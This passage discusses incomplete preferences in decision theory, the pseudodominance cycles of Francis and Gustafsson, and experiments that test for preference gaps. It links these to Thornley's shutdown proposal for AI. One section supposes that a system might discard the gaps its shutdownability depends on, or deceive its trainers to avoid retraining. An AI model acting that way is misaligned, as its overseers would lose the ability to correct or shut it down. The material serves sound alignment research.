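Gillen thought that keeping A was a mistake even when the offer of A+ was uncertain. His argument assumes that the agent would accept A+ whenever it was offered. If the offer comes, trading A for B leaves the agent with A+ instead of A, which it strictly prefers. If the offer doesn't come, the agent has B instead of A, and it has no preference between them. So trading is sometimes better and never worse. He also appealed to regret, saying that if he found himself with A when he might have reached A+, he would wish he had chosen differently, however hard A and B were to compare.

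Thornley distinguished two relations between lotteries. A state is one way in which the chance events could turn out.

- **Statewise dominance.** X dominates Y if the agent weakly prefers the result of X in every state, and strictly prefers it in at least one.
- **Statewise pseudodominance.** X pseudodominates Y if in every state the agent either weakly prefers the result of X or has a gap between the results, and it strictly prefers the result of X in at least one.

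The even lottery between A+ and B pseudodominates A but does not dominate it. Thornley expects advanced agents to prefer any lottery that dominates another, because an agent that didn't would give up something it cares about and get nothing in return. An agent that keeps A gives up a dollar in the state where the offer comes, but in return it has the egg instead of the album in the state where no offer comes. On one of its functions, having the egg instead of the album is worth $99.

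Gillen also objected that Thornley was inventing a new preference about the lottery, when everything should follow from preferences about final outcomes. Thornley answered that the agent's attitude to the lottery depends only on the possible outcomes and their probabilities. Preferences about outcomes limit what that attitude can be but do not determine it.

His main argument against pseudodominance is that it leads to a cycle. Suppose a fair coin decides what each of the following options gives, except for two that give the same thing either way.

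| Option | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| B for certain | B | B |
| Lottery 1 | B− | A+ |
| A for certain | A | A |
| Lottery 2 | A− | B+ |

Each option pseudodominates the one below it. B is better than B− on heads, for instance, and the agent cannot compare B with A+ on tails. But Lottery 2 also pseudodominates B, since B+ is better than B on tails and the agent cannot compare A− with B on heads. An agent that always preferred the pseudodominating option would have circular preferences. Heads and tails stay fixed throughout the table, though Gillen suspected Thornley was rearranging the states between comparisons.

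*Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* (Francis and Gustafsson 2025) gives a neater circle, using three gambles over three equally likely states. The first gamble yields A+, B, A across the states, the second A, A+, B, and the third B, A, A+. All three offer the same prizes with the same chances and differ only in which state yields which prize. Yet the first pseudodominates the second, the second the third, and the third the first. Francis and Gustafsson therefore reject the principle. They add that the best money pumps against circular preferences need fewer assumptions than those against incomplete ones, so someone who resists the pump for completeness can still use the circle against Gillen.

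### Take the money

Rejecting pseudodominance leaves open how an agent with gaps in its preferences should compare lotteries. *Take the sugar* (Hare 2010) discusses a case in which looking at each state separately seems to err in the opposite direction. In a case of the same form, a fair coin will decide whether you get the safari or the diving holiday from the earlier puzzle.

| Ticket | Heads | Tails |
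|---|---|---|
| Plain ticket | Safari | Diving |
| Cash ticket | Diving and $50 | Safari and $50 |

Whichever way the coin lands, you will have no preference between what the two tickets give you. But the cash ticket offers the same chance of each holiday, plus $50. Hare favours taking the cash ticket.

Philosophers who disagree appeal to a principle that Francis and Gustafsson call Statewise Maximality. It says that if, in every state, you could rationally lack a preference for one gamble's result over another's, you may lack a preference for the first gamble over the second. One argument for it is that you may defer to a better-informed version of yourself. If you knew how the coin had landed, you would not prefer the cash ticket, so you need not prefer it now.

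Francis and Gustafsson answer that this kind of deference fails even in simple cases without any gaps. Suppose one ticket pays a bonus on heads and another pays the same bonus on tails. You should be indifferent between them now, even though you would certainly not be indifferent once you knew the result. Or suppose you can bet on heads, bet on tails or not bet. You know that once you learned the result, you would wish you had placed one of the bets, but it may still be right not to bet.

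Their own argument starts with outcomes that are easy to compare. If one outcome is at least as good as another in every respect you care about, you should not mind which side of a fair coin brings which. An apple and an orange are each better than poison in every respect, so you should not mind whether heads brings the apple and tails the poison or the reverse, and the same goes for the orange and the poison. They then consider four gambles over three equally likely states.

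| Gamble | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| G₁ | Apple | Orange | Poison |
| G₂ | Poison | Orange | Apple |
| G₃ | Orange | Poison | Apple |
| G₄ | Orange | Apple | Poison |

Each step down the table swaps poison with a fruit in two states and leaves the third unchanged. By the sure-thing principle, you should ignore states in which two gambles give the same result, so you should be indifferent at each step and, by transitivity, between G₁ and G₄. These differ only in that the apple and the orange have changed places, so you should not mind which side of a coin brings which fruit, even if you cannot rank the fruits.

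Likewise, you should be indifferent between the plain holiday ticket and its mirror image, which gives diving on heads and the safari on tails. The cash ticket gives the same holiday as the mirror image plus $50, whichever way the coin lands, so by transitivity you should prefer the cash ticket to the plain one. Someone could reject the premise about apples and poison, but Francis and Gustafsson think that would mean giving up reasoning from probabilities almost entirely.

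An agent that compares lotteries by a set of utility functions reaches the same verdict, because the cash ticket is $50 better on every function. Wentworth and Lorell also need something like Stochastic Dominance, the principle that supports the cash ticket, since they judge a contract by how often each result occurs rather than by what happens in each state. But the principle doesn't help Gillen, because it requires the preferred gamble to be at least as likely as the other to give something at least as good as A. Keeping A is certain to do so, while the lottery between A+ and B does so only half the time.

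Another principle casts doubt on the utility functions themselves. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* examines the idea that you can prefer one lottery to another only if you prefer some outcome of the first to some outcome of the second. Combined with natural assumptions about incomplete preferences, this principle conflicts with the independence axiom, though it sounds hard to deny. Francis and Gustafsson reject it with an example in which you choose between a job that pays $160,000 with 35 days of holiday and a coin toss between $100,000 with 55 days and $200,000 with 5 days. You may be unable to rank the certain package against either outcome of the toss. Yet the toss averages $150,000 and 30 days, so if you value money and days in proportion to their amount, you should prefer the certain package.

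In *Share the Sugar*, Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024) turn this conflict into an argument against incomparability in value. They show that, given plausible background assumptions, incomparability makes a weak form of Negative Dominance incompatible with a weak form of the ex ante Pareto principle. Under that Pareto principle, a lottery is better if it gives some people unambiguously better prospects and everyone else equally good ones. Someone who accepted both principles would have grounds for completeness that don't depend on money pumps. A defender of incomparability has to give up one of the principles, and the job example suggests that it should be Negative Dominance.

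### Does an agent have a reason to keep its gaps?

An agent usually has a reason to protect its strict preferences. If it prefers x to y and lets someone reverse this, it will later choose y, which is worse by its present preferences. Thornley points out that an agent has no such reason to protect a gap. If it has a gap between x and y and comes to prefer x, it will later choose x, which is not worse than y by its present preferences. He calls this a serious limitation of his shutdown proposal, because a system might discard the gaps on which the proposal depends.

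Tim L. Williamson offers a possible answer. He argues that an agent with gaps in its preferences will often prefer to keep them, because filling one in can lead it to make other choices that look bad to it now. Thornley had not found a short version of the argument convincing and had not yet studied the full one.

Some ways of completing one's preferences are bad. In Seamus Bradley's example, neither of the agent's two advisers ranks the compromise first. If the agent tosses a coin and permanently adopts one adviser's ranking, it has an even chance of getting each adviser's favourite, a gamble that both advisers value at 50. If it leaves its preferences incomplete, it can take the compromise, which both value at 90. The agent therefore strictly prefers leaving its preferences incomplete to completing them by coin toss, a stronger result than Wentworth found in Thornley's examples.

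But the agent could instead complete its preferences by averaging the two advisers, and it would still take the compromise. When an agent knows its offers, or at least their probabilities, and includes lotteries among its plans, any undominated plan is best on some weighting of its utility functions, so the agent can adopt that weighting and lose nothing. The example is a reason to choose a completion carefully, but it does not show that the agent needs to keep its preferences incomplete.

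A small cost or payment can therefore decide whether the agent completes its preferences. If changing them cost the agent a cent, any plan that included the change would be worse than the same plan without it, so an agent that follows the Caprice Rule would leave its preferences incomplete. If someone paid it a cent to complete them in whatever way it liked, it would do so, because it could choose a completion that led to the same results and have the cent as well.

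An agent would turn down the cent only if it cared about having the gaps. Thornley considered training systems to want to keep their current preferences, gaps included. Such a desire might ordinarily lead a system to deceive its trainers to avoid retraining, but he thought its incomplete preferences would reduce this danger. He hoped that training against self-modification in many settings might produce a general desire of this kind, but said he would not want to rely on it.

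## What behavioural tests for completeness can and cannot show

A designer who wants an AI system to keep its preferential gaps needs a way to check that it still has them. Economists face the same problem with people and have run experiments on it for about twenty years.

Most of the tests look for a pattern of choices that no complete ranking would produce. The tests differ in what the observer varies, and each pattern has at least one explanation other than incomplete preferences.

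| What the observer does | Pattern that suggests a gap | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly improves one option | Takes A+ over A, but has no preference between either and B | A threshold of perception, intransitive indifference |
| Repeats a choice after a reset | Sometimes A and sometimes B, in proportions that a small improvement does not change | Noise, changing tastes |
| Changes the order of offers | Results that no single ranking fits | Changing tastes, caring about what one turned down |
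| Pays for a shift in probability between A and B | Refuses in both directions | A liking for particular odds, inattention |
| Allows the subject to put off the choice | Gives up money to wait | Hope of learning more, dislike of all the options |
| Allows the subject to randomise | Randomises over a range of offers | A liking for hedging, not bothering to be exact |

### Improving one option

The small-improvement test can be run in a single sitting. The agent chooses A over B, then trades A for B, and then refuses to trade B for A+, a slightly better version of A. The first two choices suggest that it strictly prefers neither A nor B, and the refusal suggests that it cannot rank them, rather than that it is indifferent between them. This reasoning assumes that the agent treats each offer as the last. An agent that prefers B to both A and A+ could make the same choices if it knew the later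 offers in advance, because it could take A first and still end up with B.

A perceptual threshold can produce the same pattern. Suppose an agent has a complete scale of value but notices only differences of more than a dollar. On its scale, A is worth $10.00, B $10.50 and A+ $11.20. It chooses A+ over A, but it cannot tell B from either of them.

A second improvement can rule this out. Suppose A++ is worth $12.40, enough for the agent to notice that it is better than A+. A and A++ are more than two dollars apart, so B cannot be within a dollar of both. An agent with a fixed threshold must therefore have a preference between B and at least one of them. The owner of the egg and the album may still have no preference after several improvements, each of which she notices. But her threshold might be higher for unlike things, since it is easier to compare two sums of money than an egg and an album.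 Her choices would then look the same whether she had a ranking that she could not detect or no ranking.

What an observer infers also depends on which options are presented together. *Asymmetric Dominance, Deferral and Status Quo Bias in a Theory of Choice* (Gerasimou, 2012) models someone who chooses an option only if nothing on offer is better and it is better than something else on offer. The model explains the attraction effect, in which people choose an option more often when a clearly worse version of it is also available. Such a person always takes A+ when offered A, A+ and B together, because A+ is better than A and B is not better than either. An observer might conclude that the person prefers A+ to B, but the same person might take either one if offered only those two.

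### Separating indifference from indecision

In *Indifference or indecisiveness?*, Eliaz and Ok (2006) dispute the common belief in economics that preferences revealed by choice must be complete. Their theory relaxes the Weak Axiom of Revealed Preference, a standard condition for consistent choice. Under that axiom, someone who chooses x and rejects y from one menu never finds y acceptable in a menu that contains x.

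An agent with a gap between A and B can violate the axiom. Offered only A and B, it would accept either. With A+ added, it would accept A+ or B but reject A. Since it accepts B and rejects A from the larger menu, the axiom implies that it should also reject A from the smaller one. If the agent were indifferent between A and B, adding A+ would have ruled out both. A new option can therefore rule out just one of two options when the agent cannot rank them, but not when it is indifferent between them. Eliaz and Ok show that a weaker axiom, combined with other standard conditions, can still support a theory of choice with and without risk.

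This method requires the observer to know every option the agent would accept, not just the one it takes. Danan (2005) explains in *Towards a Positive Economic Theory of Indecisiveness* that choosing x from a pair straightforwardly reveals a weak preference for x only if we assume that preferences are complete.

We can infer a gap from the menus in the example only if we assume that indifference is transitive. Without that assumption, the acceptable options also fit an agent that prefers A+ to A but is indifferent between A and B and between A+ and B. So the method doesn't necessarily conflict with Mandler's claim that one-shot choices can never distinguish indifference from incompleteness.

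Mandler's (2025) approach in *The Myth of the Indifference Curve* gives a reason for that assumption. Mandler counts two options as indifferent if exactly the same options are better than each of them and exactly the same are worse. This is equivalent to the earlier criterion that swapping indifferent options is always safe.

For example, the egg with two dollars (A+) is better than the egg with one (A), but not better than the album (B). An agent can harmlessly trade A+ for B, but if it then trades B for A, it ends up a dollar worse off than it started. If exactly the same options were better than A and B, there would be no option like A+ to start from, because anything better than A would also be better than B.

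The definition takes the agent's strict preferences as given, so an observer has to establish those first. It also needs enough other options for comparison. If A and B were the only two options, nothing would be better or worse than either, and the definition would count them as indifferent however hard they were to compare. Nor does it distinguish gaps in an agent's preferences from thresholds below which the agent notices no difference. The agent that notices only differences of more than a dollar can lose money by swapping A+ for B and B for A, so the definition does not count A and B as indifferent for that agent either.

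### Repeating a choice or changing the order

An agent that takes A on some occasions and B on others may just be indifferent between them. Dohmen and Gerasimou (2025) note that researchers often treat such variation as evidence against stable, complete and transitive preferences.

Indifference seems to be common. Gerasimou (2021), in *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences*, asked 138 people to choose from 50 menus of gift cards, letting them select as many as they liked from each. Anyone who selected a whole menu could receive a random item from it, so people had a reason not to select everything unless they were happy with any of the items. The choices of 100 people came close to maximising a complete ranking, and 83 per cent of those rankings contained at least one indifference.

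The observer therefore has to repeat the choice between A+ and B as well, and compare the proportions. But a noisy agent with a complete ranking may hardly respond to a small improvement. In a common model of noise, the probability of choosing X over Y is

1/(1 + e^(−d/s)),

where d is how much more X is worth to the agent and s measures the noise. If A and B are worth the same and s is $20, adding a dollar to A raises its chance of being chosen from 50 to about 51.2 per cent. An observer would need roughly 25,000 repetitions of each choice to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

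A quicker check is to offer the agent a choice between A and A+. With the same amount of noise, it would take A+ only 51.2 per cent of the time. If it takes A+ every time, noise of this kind cannot explain the other choices.

An agent that draws a new complete ranking at random before each run is harder to rule out. Every ranking it draws could place A+ above A, while some place B above both and others place B below both. The observer can try adding a compromise, such as the earlier option C, which was worth 40 on both utility functions, while A and B were each worth 100 on one and 0 on the other. On any weighted average of the two functions, either A or B is worth at least 50, so an agent that draws its weights at random never takes C. An agent with gaps may take C but need not, so the observer learns little if the agent never takes it.

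These tests require resetting the agent's memory, because memory can hide a preferential gap. Suppose only the agent's last choice counts, and it never chooses an option worse than one it has already turned down. The observer first offers A+ or B, and the agent takes B. The observer then offers A or B fifty times. Because the agent has turned down A+, which is better than A, it must take B every time, and the observer concludes that it prefers B to A. If the agent had never been offered A+, it could have taken either option each time.

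Memory can also make choices vary for reasons unrelated to gaps in a person's preferences. Someone who had coffee yesterday may want tea today because they like variety, and they may still have a complete ranking of two-day sequences. Choosing something may also change how much a person likes it, and Granic's *Does choice change preferences* tests this possibility. Experimenters cannot erase a person's memory of earlier choices, so they often compare different groups of people. This shows how a treatment affects choices on average, but it cannot show directly what one person would have done without that memory.

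The two-tree test, which changes the order of offers, rules out a single fixed ranking. But an agent that drew a new ranking for each tree could produce the same results, as could one that cared about what it had turned down.

### Paying for a shift in probability

Another test starts with a lottery between A and B and offers the agent money to change the odds. An indifferent agent should accept a payment to shift probability in either direction. An agent with a strong enough preference should refuse to shift probability towards the option it likes less. If the agent refuses both shifts, that suggests a preferential gap between A and B. Wentworth's machine, which will not pay to change the state of its shutdown button in either direction, is a variation on this test.

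The size of the shift matters. Suppose the owner of the egg and the album, whose two utility functions put B $99 above and $99 below A, accepts m dollars to move probability δ from B to A. The value of her lottery changes by

m − 99δ on the first function and m + 99δ on the second.

For a shift of ten percentage points and a payment of one dollar, the changes are −$8.90 and +$10.90, so she may refuse. For a shift of half a percentage point and the same payment, they are about +$0.50 and +$1.50, so she should accept. The same is true of shifts in the other direction. An observer who keeps offering one dollar for smaller and smaller shifts will eventually find that she accepts them all, and may mistake the gap in her preferences for indifference.

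Some people with complete preferences would also refuse in both directions. A mother who tosses a coin to choose between her two children may turn down small payments to favour either child, because she strictly prefers even odds. That preference violates independence but not completeness. To distinguish her from someone with a preferential gap, an observer could start from odds of 80 to 20. The mother should then welcome a shift towards even odds, while someone with a gap might still refuse it.

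Experimental results are similarly ambiguous. *Choice, deferral, and consistency* (Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues, 2022) describes work by Marina Agranov and Pietro Ortoleva in which people chose between two lotteries or set the odds of getting each, in steps of ten percentage points. Many people randomised over a wide range of offers. Agranov and Ortoleva say this might suggest incomplete preferences, but that incompleteness cannot be formally separated from complete preferences that violate independence.

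### Putting off the choice

In *Are preferences complete?*, Danan and Ziegelmeyer (2006) let people postpone a choice at a small cost. According to Costa-Gomes and colleagues, each person could commit at once to either a lottery or a sum of cash, with a small bonus added, or keep both options open for a week.

If you like the lottery at least as much as the cash, the lottery with the bonus is better than anything you could choose next week from the original pair, so you should commit to it now. If you prefer the cash, you should commit to the cash with the bonus. Anyone who gives up the bonus to choose next week therefore lacks a complete ranking that they expect to stay the same for a week. Danan and Ziegelmeyer conclude that people's preferences are "significantly incomplete".

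The weak point is the assumption that your ranking will stay the same. You could have a complete ranking now and a different one next week, and still reasonably pay to wait. For example, your car might be making a strange noise, and by next week you will know whether you need the cash for repairs.

A gap in preferences can also have the opposite effect. *On the aversion to incomplete preferences* (Arlegi, Bourgeois-Gironde and Hualde, 2020) models people who dislike facing a comparison they do not expect to resolve later. Such a person would rather be given either x or y alone than have to choose between them. Offered the chance to wait, they would commit immediately, so the test would miss their gap.

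People may also defer because they like none of the options. Gerasimou (2012) suggests a way to tell the two reasons apart. If you leave a shop empty-handed because nothing is good enough, adding another product should not put you off one you would otherwise have bought. But the economist Thomas Schelling once went to buy an encyclopedia, found two attractive ones and bought neither, although he would happily have bought either on its own. This makes sense if he buys only when one option is better than all the others. Gerasimou argues against treating "buy nothing" as one more option in a ranking, because that would make Schelling's choices look inconsistent.

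The largest of these experiments with detailed results available here is by Costa-Gomes and colleagues, who analysed 282 people choosing headsets at the University of St Andrews.

They presented 26 menus, each with two to five headsets from a set of five. One group of 128 people had to choose from every menu, while the other 154 could defer. One person in four would win a headset, and a winner who had deferred lost £1 or 50p, depending on the session.

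About a third of those who could defer did so at least once, typically at around twelve menus. The choices made by people who could defer were more consistent, with no cycles in 71 per cent of cases, compared with 57 per cent among those who had to choose.

Part of this difference arises because people who make fewer choices have fewer chances to contradict themselves. Costa-Gomes and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the share of random choosers who would appear consistent on the same menus. The figures are then about 61 and 57 per cent, so the gap shrinks from 14 percentage points to 4.

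The pattern of deferrals is more informative. One participant chose headset v over w and y, and also chose z over them, but deferred when the menu contained both v and z. A model in which people choose only if one option is better than all the others fitted 81 per cent of the deferring participants better than a complete ranking did, and fitted 30 per cent perfectly.

Some people had other reasons to defer. In the first experiment, the researchers excluded 58 people who had deferred even when only one headset was on offer. Participants in that experiment could also try out the headsets before their final choice, so they might have deferred to learn more. Participants in the second experiment could not try them out, yet they deferred about as often. Costa-Gomes and colleagues acknowledge that deferral alone cannot identify incomplete preferences.

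Gerasimou (2026), in *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences*, lets participants select several options or defer the choice. Selecting both A and B can then indicate indifference, while deferring can indicate indecision. Each participant made 50 decisions. Complete rankings best explained the decisions of 33 per cent of participants, and models of incomplete preferences best explained those of another 22 per cent. None of the models explained the rest well. Gerasimou reports that the incomplete preferences often showed the predicted differences between indifference and indecision, which no earlier experiment had documented.

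### Letting people randomise

In *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*, Cettolin and Riedl (2019) had people choose repeatedly between a lottery with known odds, which varied, and a bet with unknown odds. Both had the same two prizes. Participants could also let a randomising device choose. As the known odds improve, someone with a complete ranking would normally switch from the bet to the lottery, and would be indifferent between them at no more than one level of those odds. About half the participants chose to randomise more than once.

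This pattern conflicts with complete preferences only if those preferences also satisfy Certainty Independence, which requires, roughly, that mixing each of two prospects with the same sure result does not change how a person ranks them. Someone who likes hedging against unknown odds can violate this condition and still have complete preferences. Cettolin and Riedl therefore tested whether people would pay a small amount to randomise, as someone who strictly preferred randomising might. According to Costa-Gomes and colleagues, about half of those who had randomised repeatedly never paid, and about a third always did. Never paying fits a model of incomplete preferences, and always paying fits a liking for randomisation. But someone who likes randomising only slightly might also refuse to pay, so the size of the fee matters.

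In *Difficult Decisions*, Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025) try to rule out a wider range of complete preferences. They show people two shapes and let them bet on which is larger, or randomise between the two bets. For each bet, participants also state what chance of winning the same prize they would consider equally good, either as a single number or as a range. The experimenters then draw a chance of winning at random. If it is above the range, the participant gets that chance, and if it is below, the participant gets the bet. If it falls within the range, the experimenters toss a coin to decide between them.

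Suppose someone gives a range of 45 to 55 per cent for each bet and randomises evenly between the bets. Halevy and colleagues prove that this combination cannot be explained even by very general models in which preferences are complete and people like to hedge. Many of their participants' choices fitted ordinary expected utility, but those that did not were often incompatible with the more general models too.

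One might suspect that people give a range because they cannot be bothered to find the exact number. Someone who values the bet at exactly 50 per cent loses very little by stating 45 to 55. If every chance from 0 to 100 per cent is equally likely to be drawn, the expected loss is

½ × (0.05)² = 0.00125,

or about an eighth of one per cent of the prize. But participants tended to take longer when they gave a range, which suggests that they were not just saving effort.

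In this experiment, a limit on perception causes the gap in people's preferences, so it is not a rival explanation for that gap. Everyone prefers more money, but people who cannot see which shape is larger may be unable to rank the bets. The results therefore concern imprecise beliefs and do not show whether people can compare an egg with an album.

Nielsen and Rigotti (2022), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, find evidence of imprecise tastes as well. They use an algorithm to estimate participants' preferences from their choices between gambles, and pay participants according to the estimate. They report that 39 per cent of participants express incompleteness, and that the level of incompleteness is about the same when the odds are known. Halevy and colleagues object that this method does not always give people an incentive to answer truthfully, and that participants who strictly prefer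 to randomise have no way to train the algorithm to randomise.

A liking for randomisation may be less common than this objection suggests. *Motivating Mixtures* (Adeney, 2026) compares three explanations of why people mix lotteries: they strictly prefer mixtures, they choose noisily, or they are uncertain about their preferences. Fewer than 15 per cent of the observations fit preferences that would make people like mixtures. This weakens the first explanation, but noise still has to be ruled out.

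### Testing artificial agents

Artificial agents are easier to test in one respect, because an experimenter can erase their memory and repeat a choice exactly. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) trained simple agents to collect coins in small grid worlds where the agents could also affect when they were shut down. The researchers wanted the agents to collect coins effectively in the time available, but to choose at random between a shorter and a longer run.

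The reward for a run depended on the share of coins the agent collected out of those available in a run of that length. The reward also fell each time the agent repeated a length in the same series. The agent could not tell how many runs had come before, so its best policy was to choose lengths at random with equal probability. The agents learned to collect coins effectively and to vary the length of their runs.

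The researchers measured this variation by its entropy, which is one bit if an agent chooses two lengths equally often and about 0.47 bits if it chooses one of them 90 per cent of the time. High entropy alone does not show a gap in the agent's preferences, because an indifferent agent could also choose at random. Stronger evidence would be an agent that still chose both lengths equally often when one offered more valuable coins, but reliably took the more valuable coins within each length.

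Even then, an observer could say that the agent has a complete ranking, which orders runs by the share of available coins the agent collects. Such an agent would be indifferent between a short run and a long run if it collected every coin in both, whatever the coins were worth.

Memory would be a problem here too. An agent that remembered its earlier runs could earn more by alternating between short and long ones. An observer who only counted how many runs of each length there were over a whole series would see the same even split, although every choice after the first was predictable.

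### What the agent ranks

We can redescribe any finite record of choices in a similar way. If we include the whole history in every description, as the academic might when excusing the payments to the dean, no prospect appears in more than one choice. We can then rank whatever the agent took above whatever it refused, and no other choice will contradict that ranking. Even an agent that ends the souring pump with the plain egg will appear to have got what it ranked highest.

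If the agent's memory is completely reset between runs, its ranking cannot depend on earlier runs. But it could still depend on what happened earlier in the same run, or on which options were on the menu.

We could also explain any record of choices by saying that the agent cannot compare any of its options, because an agent with no strict preferences may choose anything. The two-tree test avoids this problem by assuming that the agent prefers having the $50.

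Choices can therefore reveal a gap only if the observer assumes something about what the agent ranks. Suppose the owner of the album refuses to trade it for the egg, even when someone adds a dollar to the offer. If she cares only about the egg, the album and the money, and we know that she had no preference between the egg and the album before the dollar was added, her refusal is evidence of a gap. If she also dislikes going back on a decision, she may have a complete ranking in which sticking with the album is worth more to her than the extra dollar.
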